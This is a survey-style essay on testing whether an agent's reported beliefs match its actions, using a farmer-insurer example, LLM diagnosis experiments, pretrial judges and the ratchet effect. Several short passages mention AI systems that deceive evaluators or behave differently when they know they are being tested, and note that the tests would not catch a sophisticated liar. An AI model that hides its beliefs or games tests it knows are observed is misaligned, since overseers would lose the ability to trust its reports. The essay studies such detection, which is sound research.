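Yamin and colleagues turn this comparison into a general test of whether a reported belief could be the one behind an agent's actions. Their test allows for agents who don't always choose the best action. Let v_a(p) be the expected utility of action a at belief p. The agent takes each action with some probability q_a, and sets these probabilities to maximise

$$\sum_a q_a\,v_a(p)-C(q),$$

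where C is a strictly convex function that makes some mixtures of actions more costly than others. If C matters little, the agent almost always takes the best action. Other versions of C describe an agent whose tastes vary in ways the observer can't see, or one who is reluctant to depart from a default.

In this model, evidence such as the barometer can affect the action only by changing the belief. For a given belief, the action is either determined or drawn at random with fixed odds, so it carries no further information about the weather. Among cases with the same reported belief, the action and the weather must therefore be statistically independent, but in the farmer's record they are not.

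The argument works for any utility that depends on the action and the state, not just the payoffs of 60, 100 and 0, so the insurer can run the test without first separating beliefs from preferences. The farmer doesn't have to be right about the weather either. Yamin and colleagues show that independence holds even for agents who distort probabilities or weigh losses more heavily than gains, as long as the evidence affects their choices only through their beliefs.

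However, the utility must not depend on the evidence itself. If it could, the farmer might like harvesting when the barometer is low. He would then harvest more often before rain without having any belief about rain, and no observer could distinguish him from a farmer who took the low barometer as a warning. Any pattern of actions would be consistent with any report. Yamin and colleagues therefore treat all the predictive information in an agent's actions as part of its belief. This can be unfair to an honest agent. Suppose a harvesting crew charges less on cloudy days, and the farmer doesn't realise that clouds make rain more likely. He will harvest more often before rain and fail the test, although he reports exactly what he believes.

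Independence alone is too easy to satisfy. A farmer who draws his reports from a hat and tosses a coin to decide whether to harvest passes, because his actions are unrelated to anything. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require actions to respond to beliefs in a consistent direction. Their condition, cyclic monotonicity, says that for any list of beliefs p₁, …, p_M that returns to its start, so that p_{M+1} = p₁,

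$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_a q_a(p_m)\,\big[v_a(p_m)-v_a(p_{m+1})\big]\ge 0.$$

The condition above holds because, at each belief, the agent could have used the mixture of actions it uses at the previous belief on the list, but preferred the mixture it chose. Each comparison gives an inequality. Adding these inequalities around the cycle cancels every term in C and leaves the condition.

The condition is simpler with two states. Let d_a be how much more an action earns in the rain than in dry weather, which is −100 for waiting, −40 for covering the crop and 0 for harvesting. As the farmer's reported probability of rain rises, he must shift towards actions that do relatively well in the rain, so that the average of d_a over his actions doesn't fall. An insurer who doesn't know the payoffs can check whether any values of d_a would make this true. With only two actions, the farmer passes if he harvests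 steadily more often, or steadily less often, as his reports rise. If he harvested on 20 per cent of days when he reported 0.1, 70 per cent when he reported 0.4 and 30 per cent when he reported 0.8, no payoffs could explain his choices.

Yamin and colleagues prove that such data allow no further tests beyond these two conditions without assumptions about payoffs. If both conditions hold, an agent that really held the reported beliefs could have produced the same data.

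But an agent who lied could also pass both tests. Suppose the farmer always reports half of what he believes, so that he says 0.3 when he believes 0.6. He passes one test because his belief can still be worked out from his report, so his actions add no information. He passes the other because he still harvests more often as his reports rise. If his beliefs are accurate, it will rain on 60 per cent of the days for which he reported 0.3, but an honest farmer with poor judgement could have the same record. Yamin and colleagues likewise warn that their tests would not detect deliberate deception by a sufficiently sophisticated agent.

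### Language models as diagnosticians

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models assessed patients for heart disease and diabetes using real records, and for the causes of fever and crying in children using probability models that a paediatric expert had built. In each setting, the researchers ran 200 cases five times each. They asked a model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, so that the stated probability could not influence the decision, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

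Independence failed in all 16 combinations of model and setting. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the report alone, and then from the report and the action together. In the farmer's record, adding the action lowers the average squared error by about 7 per cent, from 0.21 to 0.195. The reduction averaged 15 per cent for Llama and between 5 and 6 per cent for the other three models. Recalibrating the reports did not restore independence, because rescaling a number can't add information to it.

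Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. The averages support this, but the discrepancies vary widely between settings. On fever, adding the action reduced the error by only 2 per cent on average. On heart disease, it reduced the error by 10 per cent for GPT-5 at high reasoning and by 22 per cent for DeepSeek. A doctor who saw only DeepSeek's stated probability of heart disease would have missed a good deal of the information in its decision.

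The models did better on monotonicity. In 9 of the 16 combinations, decisions clearly shifted in a consistent direction as the reported probability rose. Six more were compatible with the weaker version of the condition, and only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated it.

The researchers also told the models that the reports would be scored by squared error, as under the quadratic scoring rule. This changed the reports from DeepSeek and both settings of GPT-5 about as much as asking again did, but it changed Llama's reports considerably more.

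### Would another action have done better?

An insurer who has never asked the farmer for a report can still check his choices against the weather record. If the insurer knows that harvesting pays 60 and that waiting pays 100 on a dry day and 0 otherwise, he can compare what the farmer earned with what the other choice would have earned. On the 40 harvest days, the farmer earned 40 × 60 = 2,400. He would have earned 2,200 by waiting, because 22 of those days were dry. On the 60 waiting days he earned 4,800, and he would have earned 3,600 by harvesting. So he could not have gained by replacing every harvest with a wait, or every wait with a harvest.

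Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, show that this is the observable mark of an agent who maximises expected utility given some private information. If P(a, θ) is the share of cases in which the agent took action a and the state was θ, then for every action a and every alternative b,

$$\sum_\theta P(a,\theta)\,u(a,\theta)\;\ge\;\sum_\theta P(a,\theta)\,u(b,\theta).$$

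This condition is called "no improving action switches". If the farmer's beliefs are accurate, the share of harvest days with rain equals the average of his beliefs on those days. He harvests only when his belief is at least 0.4, so that average must be at least 0.4. Conversely, suppose the share of rainy days is at least 0.4 when he harvests and at most 0.4 when he waits. An imaginary farmer who received only two signals, one meaning a 45 per cent chance of rain and the other 20 per cent, would have produced the same record by choosing optimally.

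The method needs the payoffs, a record that matches each action to the state that followed, and an agent whose beliefs are right on average. In an early draft, Caplin and Martin (2011) justify the last assumption by supposing that the agent has learned by trial and error, in a familiar environment, what its perceptions mean. With all three, the insurer can determine that the farmer's average belief on harvest days was 0.45, but can find only a range for the belief on any single day. The farmer might have believed 0.45 on every harvest day, or 0.4 on half of them and 0.5 on the rest.

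If the insurer doesn't know the payoffs, the same record can narrow them down. It rained on 20% of the days when the farmer waited and 45% of the days when he harvested, so his threshold must lie between 0.2 and 0.45. If the insurer is right about how many dollars harvesting and waiting pay, a dollar in the rain must be worth between about 0.8 and 2.7 times as much to the farmer as a dollar on a dry day. The weather record limits this ratio, which bets alone could not do, because the insurer now assumes that the farmer's beliefs are accurate.

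Choices can pass the test even when they look crudely biased towards one option. In one of Caplin and Martin's examples, a person chooses between two positions, and the better prize is equally likely to be in either. She picks the first position 90 per cent of the time when the better prize is there and 70 per cent of the time when it isn't. She gets the better prize 56 per cent of the time when she picks the first position and 75 per cent of the time when she picks the second, so she could not improve her results by always switching from either one to the other.

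People also pass this test in simple tasks. In an experiment by Dean and Neligh, participants looked at 100 red and blue balls and guessed whether 49 or 51 of them were red. A correct guess raised their chance of winning a cash prize by between 5 and 95 percentage points. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) find in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* that, at every level of reward, participants would not have raised their winnings by changing all their guesses of 49 to 51, or all their guesses of 51 to 49.

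However, accuracy rose from 67 per cent at the lowest reward to 75 per cent at the highest, so the participants evidently looked harder when more was at stake. Their answer of "49" was right 65 per cent of the time at the smallest reward and 74 per cent at the largest. An insurer who infers the farmer's beliefs from decisions that hardly matter to him may therefore underestimate how well informed he would be when making an important one. Caplin and colleagues report a similar pattern in a machine-learning system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The system passed the test of no improving switches but failed a stricter one, which also rules out gains from using the information gathered under other incentives.

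*Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) extends the condition to sequences of actions, such as a farmer's decisions each morning about whether to wait another day. The observer may then compare the farmer's actions only with plans he could have followed without knowing what would happen later.

### Predicting other decisions

Suppose the insurer knows that the farmer harvested on 40 days and that it rained on 30, but not which days they were. Doval and colleagues work out which beliefs are possible given such data. The farmer's beliefs on harvest days must average at least 0.4, so it rained on at least 16 of those days, and it can have rained on at most 30 of them. His average belief when harvesting was therefore between 0.4 and 0.75, instead of exactly 0.45. The totals can also contradict the assumptions. If the farmer had harvested on 80 days, at least 32 of them would have had to be rainy,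 but it rained on only 30.

The insurer may want to predict what the farmer would do if the payoffs changed. Suppose the insurer has the full record again, and the farmer acquires a second plot with a threshold of 0.25. He would harvest it on all 40 days when he harvested the first, because his belief on those days was at least 0.4. His beliefs on the other 60 days averaged 0.2. If they were all 0.2, he would not harvest the second plot on any of those days. If they were 0.25 on 48 days and zero on 12, he could harvest it on as many as 48. The insurer can therefore predict only that he would harvest the second plot on between 40 and 88 of the 100 days.

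*Counterfactuals with Latent Information* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2022) generalises this kind of prediction to games, in which each player's payoff also depends on what the others do. The observer sees how the players behave in one game and wants to predict how they would behave in another. The observer knows the payoffs but not what any player knows about the state or about the other players' information. The method assumes that everyone maximises expected utility given their information, and that the information would be the same in the new game. The prediction is a range, which the observer can calculate from a finite list of linear inequalities even though there are infinitely many possible patterns of information.

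The inequalities come from imagining an adviser who supplies information. Rambachan explains that a single decision-maker's choices are consistent with some private information exactly when such an adviser could have led to them. In a game, the adviser knows the state and privately recommends an action to each player, and every player must be willing to follow their recommendation.

Suppose two farmers sell to the same buyer, and harvesting today earns each of them 60 if only one harvests but 50 if both do. Waiting still earns 100 or nothing. If the second farmer also harvested on 30 of the first farmer's 40 harvest days, the first earned 30 × 50 + 10 × 60 = 2,100 on those days, but would have earned 2,200 by waiting. The first farmer's record therefore fails the test, although it looked optimal when the insurer ignored the second farmer.

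### Learning from choice frequencies alone

An observer who sees the same agent choose from many menus may not need to know the outcomes. Suppose the price of the crop varies, so that harvesting today earns a different sure amount s each time, while waiting still earns 100 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. The farmer harvests when he believes the probability of rain is above 1 − s/100. If he puts that probability at 0.45 on 40 per cent of mornings and at 0.2 on the rest, waiting is worth 55 to him on the first kind of morning and 80 on the second.

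| Sure payoff from harvesting | Share of days on which he harvests |
|---|---|
| Below 55 | 0% |
| Between 55 and 80 | 40% |
| Above 80 | 100% |

The jumps at 55 and 80 show the farmer's two beliefs, and their sizes show how often he holds each one. Lu (2016), in *Random Choice and Private Information*, proves more generally that choice frequencies can fully identify an agent's private information. The insurer learns the complete distribution of the farmer's beliefs, but not which belief he held on a given morning. The method works in this example even if his beliefs are wrong, because the insurer never compares them with the weather.

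Lu also shows how to calculate what a menu is worth to the agent before any signal arrives. Let H(s) be the share of days on which the farmer harvests when doing so earns s. Raising s by a small amount benefits him only on the days when he harvests, so the value of the menu grows at the rate H(s). At s = 100 the menu is worth exactly 100. At s = 60 it is worth

$$100-\int_{60}^{100}H(s)\,ds\;=\;100-(20\times 0.4+20\times 1)\;=\;72.$$

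Without the barometer, the farmer's belief would always be 0.3 and he would earn 70 by waiting, so the barometer is worth 2 to him. He would wait whenever s was below 70 and harvest whenever it was above. With the barometer, he sometimes harvests when s is 60 and sometimes waits when s is 75. Lu uses this kind of dispersion in choices to tell which of two agents is better informed.

The method assumes that the farmer's choices vary only because his signals vary, and that the menu doesn't affect how likely he is to receive each signal. The second assumption may fail when an insurer can't set the price and has to wait for it to change, because crop prices may rise just when everybody expects bad weather. The farmer's tastes may also vary, which would violate the first assumption. In a supplement, Lu gives a more general model in which both beliefs and tastes vary. *Dynamic Random Subjective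 Expected Utility* (2018) describes when an analyst can use an agent's history of choices and the states that occurred to recover the agent's changing private information, even if the agent's tastes also change. Its results do not cover the limited data that researchers have in practice.

### Judges and missing outcomes

Often an action determines whether anyone will learn the outcome. A New York judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have appeared. Rambachan tests whether judges make systematic prediction mistakes in such cases. The researcher sees each defendant's recorded characteristics, the judge's decision and, for those released, whether they came to court.

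Suppose a judge releases defendants whose risk of failing to appear is below some threshold and detains those above it. Whatever the judge learns in the courtroom, the average risk must then be below the threshold among those released and above it among those detained. This must hold within every group of defendants to whom the judge applies the same threshold. Suppose the released defendants with long criminal records fail to appear 40 per cent of the time, while the detained defendants with short records would have done so at most 30 per cent of the time. Then the judge has ranked people wrongly, and no threshold or private information could justify the decisions.

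The researcher has to assume that some characteristics affect the judge's predictions but not the threshold. Without it, the judge could have a different threshold for every type of defendant, and almost any decisions would look rational. For the same reason, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that utility does not depend on the evidence.

The researcher must also put an upper limit on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear, and can do this using the outcomes of more lenient judges. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and 6 of them miss court. A lenient judge with similar cases releases 90, and 12 miss court. Even if all 10 defendants the lenient judge detained would have missed court, the total would be 22 in 100. The strict judge's 40 detained defendants therefore include at most 22 − 6 = 16 who would have failed to appear, or 40 per cent. This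 comparison is fair in New York because a rotating calendar assigns judges to shifts, which makes the assignment of cases to judges close to random within a given courtroom and period.

Rambachan tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013. Together they decided 243,118 cases. Dividing defendants by every recorded characteristic would have left about four cases in each group, so he used machine learning to sort them into ten levels of risk, based on the defendants whom other judges had released. He repeated the test under different assumptions about what could affect a judge's threshold.

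| What may affect the threshold | Judges who fail the test |
|---|---|
| No recorded characteristics | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 5 of 25 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 8 of 25 |

These figures correct for the number of judges tested, and Rambachan interprets them as showing that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes. The share depends on what the judges were trying to predict. Under New York's rules, they were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) also counted a new arrest as a bad outcome, and at least 64 per cent of the judges then failed the test.

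A judge can also fail the test because the researcher was wrong about what affects the threshold. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances that a judge learns about in court. If these make a defendant more likely to miss court, but also make the judge more reluctant to detain, the judge may appear to mispredict when the real reason for release is sympathy. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), researchers read judges' written reasons and found decisions that depended on details missing from their data. One judge was influenced by knowing that a defendant had been in custody in another jurisdiction. Rambachan's test allows for such facts if they affect the judge's prediction, but not if they affect the threshold.

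For the judges who failed, Rambachan estimated how their beliefs differed between the lowest-risk and highest-risk tenths of defendants. Wherever the estimates were precise enough to be informative, these judges underreacted, treating the two groups as more alike than they were. The largest errors all involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest tenths.

The estimates give a range for how much a judge's beliefs change from one group to another, but they do not reveal the beliefs themselves. Suppose the true chance of missing court is 4/5 in one group and 1/5 in another, so the odds differ by a factor of 16. A judge who believes the chances are 2/3 and 1/3 thinks the odds differ by a factor of only 4, and so does a judge who believes they are 3/4 and 3/7. Even if the estimates gave this factor exactly, the researcher could not use them to tell the two judges apart.

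## What if the agent knows it is being watched?

An insurer who learns something from the harvest will probably want to use it. Suppose the insurer takes an early harvest as a sign that the farmer expects bad weather, and adds c to his next premium. If the farmer knows this, harvesting today earns him only 60 − c, so he waits when

$$100(1-p)\ge 60-c,\qquad\text{that is, when } p\le 0.4+\frac{c}{100}.$$

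A surcharge of 10 raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5. A farmer who believes the chance of rain is 0.45 would have harvested before, but now he waits, because waiting earns 55 on average and harvesting earns 50. An insurer who still uses the old threshold sees the standing crop and wrongly concludes that his belief is at most 0.4. If the beliefs of farmers in a valley were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share who harvest early would fall from 60 to 50 per cent, and the insurer might think they had become more optimistic about the weather.

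With a surcharge of 60, harvesting early earns nothing, so farmers wait whatever they believe. The insurer learns nothing and never collects the surcharge. A farmer who puts the chance of rain at 0.9 leaves a crop in the field that is worth 10 to him on average, when harvesting early would have earned him 60 without the surcharge. Growers in an information cascade also all do the same thing, but none of them is trying to hide anything.

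The insurer can change the farmer's expected rewards without meaning to. For example, an agronomist on its staff might record harvest dates for research, while the farmers suspect that the pricing department will see them. The threshold depends on the surcharge that the farmer expects, even if nobody plans to charge it.

An insurer who knows what surcharge the farmer expects can use the new threshold. Whether the farmer harvests then shows whether the belief is above or below 0.5, which may be as useful as knowing whether it is above or below 0.4. But if some farmers expect a surcharge of 10 and others expect none, and the insurer can't tell them apart, a standing crop shows only that the belief is at most 0.5, and a harvest shows only that it is at least 0.4.

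### Hiding a lasting belief

A belief about tomorrow's rain is soon out of date, so an insurer setting next year's premium has more use for a belief that lasts. Suppose the farmer knows from long experience whether his field is exposed, with a 0.7 probability of a storm on the eve of the harvest, or sheltered, with a probability of 0.2. The insurer considers the two equally likely at first, watches what the farmer chooses at one harvest, and judges the field by that choice alone. Every later premium then includes a surcharge of 20 times the probability the insurer assigns to the field being exposed.

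A farmer with a sheltered field waits, which earns him 80 instead of 60. A farmer with an exposed field would earn 60 by harvesting and 30 by waiting, so it costs him 30 to pass for a farmer whose field is sheltered. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many premiums he still has to pay.

| Later premiums | Farmers with exposed fields | What the insurer learns |
|---|---|---|
| One | All harvest | Which kind of field it is |
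| Two | Two thirds harvest, one third wait | A harvest means an exposed field; a standing crop leaves a 1/4 chance of one |
| Three or more | All wait | Nothing |

If only one premium remains, hiding can save a farmer at most 20, which is less than it costs. The farmers therefore separate, meaning that those with different information take different actions. If three or more premiums remain, they pool, meaning that they all take the same action. The insurer then still thinks the field is equally likely to be exposed or sheltered and charges 10 a year, while a farmer who harvested would reveal what he knows and pay 20. Over three years, hiding saves him 30, which just covers its cost.

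With two premiums left, neither pattern is stable. If all the farmers with exposed fields harvested, one who waited would save 40 in premiums. If they all waited, each would save only 20 and would rather harvest. So some harvest and some wait, in proportions that lower the surcharge after a standing crop to 5. Waiting then saves exactly the 30 it costs, so farmers with exposed fields have no reason to prefer either choice.

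Economists call this the ratchet effect, because good performance tightens the agent's later terms. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) models a central planner who pays a firm a fixed sum plus a bonus per unit of output, and revises the terms after seeing how much the firm produces. The firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. Once the planner is sure that it is high, the new terms leave the firm no profit, so a productive firm may hold back output to look unproductive.

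Let Δ be the profit that the productive firm gives up in the first period by hiding, and δ the weight it puts on the second period. Let π(ν) be its second-period profit if the planner then believes with probability ν that it is unproductive. The planner's initial probability is ν₁. Freixas and colleagues prove that the firm behaves as follows.

- If Δ ≤ δπ(ν₁), it always hides.
- If Δ ≥ δπ(1), it never hides.
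- If Δ lies between these values, it hides with a probability that makes it indifferent.

The farmer likewise has to compare a cost of 30 with 10 or 20 for each later premium. The more the agent cares about the future, the less the elicitor learns. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) finds that when the players are extremely patient, an agent with something to hide has such a strong incentive to manipulate its performance that the principal learns nothing useful.

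The planner can make hiding more expensive by raising the first-period bonus, because a productive firm then loses more by holding back. If the cost of hiding always rises with the bonus, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as it would be if the planner and the firm met only once. Sometimes the planner does better by offering terms so harsh that an unproductive firm shuts down for the first period, so that a productive firm can hide only by producing nothing. Both remedies work only if the elicitor sets the rewards. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Tirole and Laffont, 1988) studies a similar two-period problem in which performance also depends on effort that the principal can't see.

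Factory workers understood the ratchet effect long before economists modelled it. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes interviews that the sociologist Stanley Mathewson published in 1931. When piece-rate workers in one department of a tyre plant raised their earnings to $12 a day, the company immediately cut the rate. After that, the workers were careful to earn no more than $7 a day, although they could have produced much more.

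Charness and colleagues reproduced the problem in the laboratory. Able workers chose between a high and a low output, and the firm then set the fee they would pay in the next stage. An able worker who chose the high output revealed that the firm could charge 50 instead of 25. When workers and firms had to stay together, many able workers held back by choosing the low output. Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In one from 1998, most participants revealed their type even when it hurt them, and those in the firm's role often failed to take advantage of the information. In another, from 1999, students and Chinese factory managers learned to hold back, but only after some time.

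### Decision-makers who want to look well informed

An agent may care only about what the observer concludes. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) considers a government that chooses policies and an opposition that recommends them. One of the two knows everything the other knows and more. The public wants to find out which, but sees only the results of the policies the government adopts.

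If both sides choose what they think best, the public may never find out, however long it watches. Suppose a safe policy yields 2 and a risky one yields either 1 or 3. The risky policy is then better if its chance of success is above one half. Babichenko gives an example with three equally common situations, in which each side assigns the risky policy the following chances of success.

| Choices | Beliefs if the opposition knows more | Beliefs if the government knows more |
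|---|---|---|
| Both choose safe | Government 0.4, opposition 0 | Government 0.4, opposition 0.4 |
| Government safe, opposition risky | Government 0.4, opposition 0.8 | Government 0.4, opposition 0.6 |
| Both choose risky | Government 0.8, opposition 0.8 | Government 0.8, opposition 0.6 |

The choices and results are the same in both cases, because the risky policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the government adopts it. The cases differ in how well the risky policy would have done in the second situation, when the government played safe and nobody could see.

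The public can tell which side is better informed if it announces a suitable test and both sides care only about winning it. In a test with two policies, the two sides choose at the same time. If they choose the same policy, the government gains points equal to the policy's result; if they choose differently, it loses that many points. The public judges the government better informed if its average score is at least zero in the long run.

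For example, suppose one policy yields 3 and the other yields 1, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If only the opposition knows which is better, it recommends the worse one. A government that tosses a coin then loses 3 points half the time and gains 1 point half the time, so it loses 1 on average, and no other way of choosing does better. If only the government knows, it can ignore its knowledge and toss a coin. The average score is then zero whatever the opposition recommends, and the government wins the tie.

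The test is bad for the public in other ways. If both sides know which policy yields 3, the opposition could easily predict a government that always adopted it, and would always recommend the other policy. The government protects itself by adopting the better policy only one time in four, which yields 1.5 on average, less than the 2 it would average by tossing a coin.

Babichenko proves that this conflict is unavoidable for tests that score every period by the same formula and compare the average with a fixed standard. With two policies, no such test can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee the government more than half of the best result it could achieve, and a government that knows nothing can already guarantee half by tossing a coin.

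No test of this kind works in general if one side sees the other's choice before making its own, as oppositions usually do. If the government moves first and chooses the safe policy, the opposition may know that the risky one would have done better but cannot prove it. A test does exist if the opposition speaks first and the choice is always between a safe policy and a risky one. It scores the opposition's advice whenever the government chooses the risky policy. But a government that knows a recommended risky policy is bad may adopt it just to prove the opposition wrong.

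The public can avoid most of the damage by testing rarely. It could apply the test only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and in the other periods make the government slightly more likely to win when its policies turn out well. The test periods become so rare that they hardly affect the average result, but there are still infinitely many of them. The public could also ask both sides to forecast the result of the policy that the government adopts, then compare the squared errors of their forecasts. Babichenko concludes that decision-makers should have to make such forecasts.

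All these solutions depend on the public's power to decide what wins. The table above still applies to someone who only studies the record of a government that did its best.

### Algorithms that give away their owner's valuation

Software can reveal its owner's private information even when it serves the owner's interest. In *Robust Learning with Private Information*, Okumura (2026) studies a buyer who uses a learning algorithm to trade repeatedly with a seller, as advertisers do when software bids for them. The buyer knows what the good is worth to them, but the algorithm must learn which actions are profitable. The seller knows which algorithm the buyer uses but not the buyer's valuation.

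Suppose the good is worth 40 to some buyers and 80 to others. The seller begins by charging 60. The buyer's algorithm tries both buying and declining, then shifts towards whichever has paid better. Buying gains 20 for a buyer who values the good at 80 and loses 20 for one who values it at 40, so the seller can soon tell the buyer's value from the purchases. From then on, the seller charges 79 if the value is 80 and 39 if it is 40. The algorithm keeps buying because a gain of 1 is better than nothing.

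Okumura proves that a seller can do this to any algorithm with no external regret. In the long run, such an algorithm does at least as well on average as any single action would have done against the same sequence of prices. Computer scientists and economists often use this standard, but it treats the prices as fixed. It compares buying at 79 with declining at 79, and leaves out the lower price the seller might have offered if the buyer had behaved differently earlier. Some other standard algorithms stop considering alternatives once one action looks best. A seller can offer these algorithms favorable terms at first and then charge more than the good is worth to the buyer.

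Okumura also constructs algorithms that protect the buyer, by the following steps.

1. The algorithm tries every action on a fixed schedule that is the same for every valuation, so its choices reveal nothing. It records the average terms for each action.
2. It works out which action is best on those terms and takes it. (A faster version keeps several actions in play while it narrows them down.)
3. It keeps comparing the terms it gets with the ones it recorded. If they drift apart by more than chance would explain, it stops trading for good.

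The algorithm's choices may reveal the valuation in the second step, but by then the seller can't change the terms much without losing the customer. If two thirds of buyers value the good at 40, the rest value it at 80, and the seller must charge everyone the same price, the best price is 40, which earns 40 per buyer, compared with about 27 at a price of 80. Against a seller who maximises long-run revenue, the protected buyer with a valuation of 80 therefore keeps at least 40 per period instead of almost nothing. Both kinds of buyer keep buying at a price of 40, so the seller can't tell them apart by their purchases.

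The algorithm protects buyers only against prices that exploit their own past behaviour. If two thirds of buyers valued the good at 80, the best single price would be 80, and the algorithm would guarantee those buyers nothing. Okumura shows that no algorithm that learns to act optimally against a fixed seller policy can improve this guarantee for one combination of valuation and seller's prior without worsening it for another.

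### When watching stays informative

An elicitor can keep using the old threshold if the agent doesn't realise that its actions have consequences. This is more common than theory suggests. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) describes an experiment with 1,294 newly hired warehouse workers whose bonuses depended on their speed relative to a target. For a randomly chosen group, the firm based future targets on current speed, which gave those workers a reason to slow down. They slowed by 0.1 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the researchers' model predicted that fully rational workers would slow by at least 5.5 per cent.

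Indifference to money doesn't explain this, because effort at the firm had risen by 12.5 per cent when it first added bonuses with fixed targets to hourly pay. A second experiment gave workers up to ten months to learn, and they slowed by only 1 per cent. In an online version, 19 per cent of warehouse workers mentioned the effect on future targets when asked for the best strategy. The share rose to 44 per cent when Abeler and colleagues simplified the scheme, and workers then held back much more. A farmer whose bill lists an item for "early harvest" would presumably realise sooner that his actions affect his future terms.

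Data from agents who had nothing to gain can also become misleading once an elicitor acts on it. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) describe a bank that learns from past borrowers which behaviour predicts repayment and then bases its lending on that behaviour. Once borrowers understand the rule, they open or close accounts to improve their scores, and the behaviour no longer predicts repayment in the same way. Awareness of being watched is also the central difficulty in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), which studies a principal that can neither restrict nor punish an AI system and learns from how it behaves in tests.

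An agent that does understand may still not care what the elicitor infers. A farmer about to retire has no future premiums to protect. In the laboratory experiment by Charness and colleagues, competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect. Able workers could show their ability when firms competed for them, because they could leave a firm that tried to exploit it. They also had less reason to hide their ability when workers competed for jobs, because the firm might not employ them in the next stage.

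The elicitor can also try to make the agent indifferent by promising not to use what it learns. Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner who could make binding promises would never do worse, since the planner could promise to do what it would have done anyway. But a planner may have no way to bind a successor, and an insurer that has just identified an exposed field will be tempted to raise the premium. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) finds that dealing with many agents can give a principal reason to keep its promises, because breaking a promise to one agent would stop all future agents from revealing anything, and the principal may value their information more than the immediate gain.

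A single agent may also be too small to affect the terms it will face. Suppose the insurer charges all 1,000 farmers in the valley the same premium, and would add 60 to it if they all harvested early. One farmer's early harvest adds only 0.06 to his own premium, which moves his threshold from 0.4 to 0.4006. The insurer can still learn what share of the farmers have beliefs above 0.4, as long as it doesn't use the answer to set individual premiums. This inference fails if the farmers agree to wait. Okumura makes a similar point about learning algorithms, which can safely respond to the current terms if their choices hardly affect later ones.

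Finally, an elicitor can correct for a distortion if its cost to the agent is known. Take the farmer who pays 30f² in overtime to harvest a share f of his crop, and who harvests half at a belief of 0.7. If the insurer adds 6f to his premium, he harvests

$$f=\frac{100p-46}{60}$$

for any belief above 0.46, so at 0.7 he harvests 40 per cent. An insurer who knows the cost of overtime and the surcharge can work backwards from 40 per cent to 0.7. More generally, Frankel and Kartik note that manipulation need not destroy any information if the agents whom the elicitor wants to treat better also find it cheaper to take higher actions. All of them exaggerate, but they stay in order, and the elicitor can allow for it.

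The correction fails when agents differ in how much they distort their actions and the elicitor can't see the difference. A farmer who plans to change insurers ignores the surcharge and harvests 40 per cent if his belief is 0.64. An insurer who doesn't know his plans can't tell whether his belief is 0.64 or 0.7.

Frankel and Kartik model this problem with two hidden traits. The natural action is the one the agent would take if nobody responded to it, and the elicitor wants to estimate it. Gaming ability determines how far the agent shifts the action when there is something to gain. The elicitor's estimate is a constant plus β times the observed action, and the agent shifts the action in proportion to β times its gaming ability. Suppose the two traits are unrelated, and that at β = 1 the shifts vary as much between agents as the natural actions do. If the constant corrects for the average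 amount of gaming, the model gives the following errors.

| Weight β on the action | Mean squared error, relative to ignoring the action |
|---|---|
| 1, which would be right if nobody gamed | 1.00 |
| 0.68, the result of re-estimating until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
| 0.59, the best weight to commit to | 0.29 |

An elicitor who takes the action at face value does no better than one who ignores it. The best weight on the action is below the one that repeated re-estimation settles on, because a lower weight gives agents less reason to game. But once the elicitor commits to a weight of 0.59, the data would justify about 0.74. Using that higher weight would bring the gaming back, so the elicitor has to keep to 0.59.

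One elicitor's promise may not be enough if others are watching too. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, show that letting more observers see an action can make it less informative to those who could already see it. If a bank starts to set the farmer's interest rate by his harvest date, the insurer may learn less from watching the same field, even though the insurer has changed nothing.

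## What does adding a question to a decision gain?

A farmer who leaves his crop standing shows that his belief in rain is at most 0.4, and the insurer could learn his exact belief from one honest answer. The insurer can't replace the harvest decision with one of its own design, but it can add a question. If the answer has consequences for the farmer, though, they may change what he does as well as what he says.

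### Paying people to judge their own choices

Researchers often ask people how sure they are of a choice they have just made. Pęski and Stewart describe how paying people for their stated confidence can distort the choice itself. Suppose a test pays $1 for a correct answer and up to $2, by the quadratic rule, for stating the probability that the answer is correct. A student has ruled out D and thinks that A is correct with probability 0.4 and B and C with probability 0.3 each.

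| Answer chosen | Honest confidence | Expected pay for the answer | Expected pay for the confidence report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | $0.40 | $1.52 | $1.92 |
| B or C | 0.3 | $0.30 | $1.58 | $1.88 |
| D | 0 | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

The student earns the most by choosing D and reporting that it is certainly wrong. The report is honest, but the researcher no longer learns which answer the student thought was most likely.

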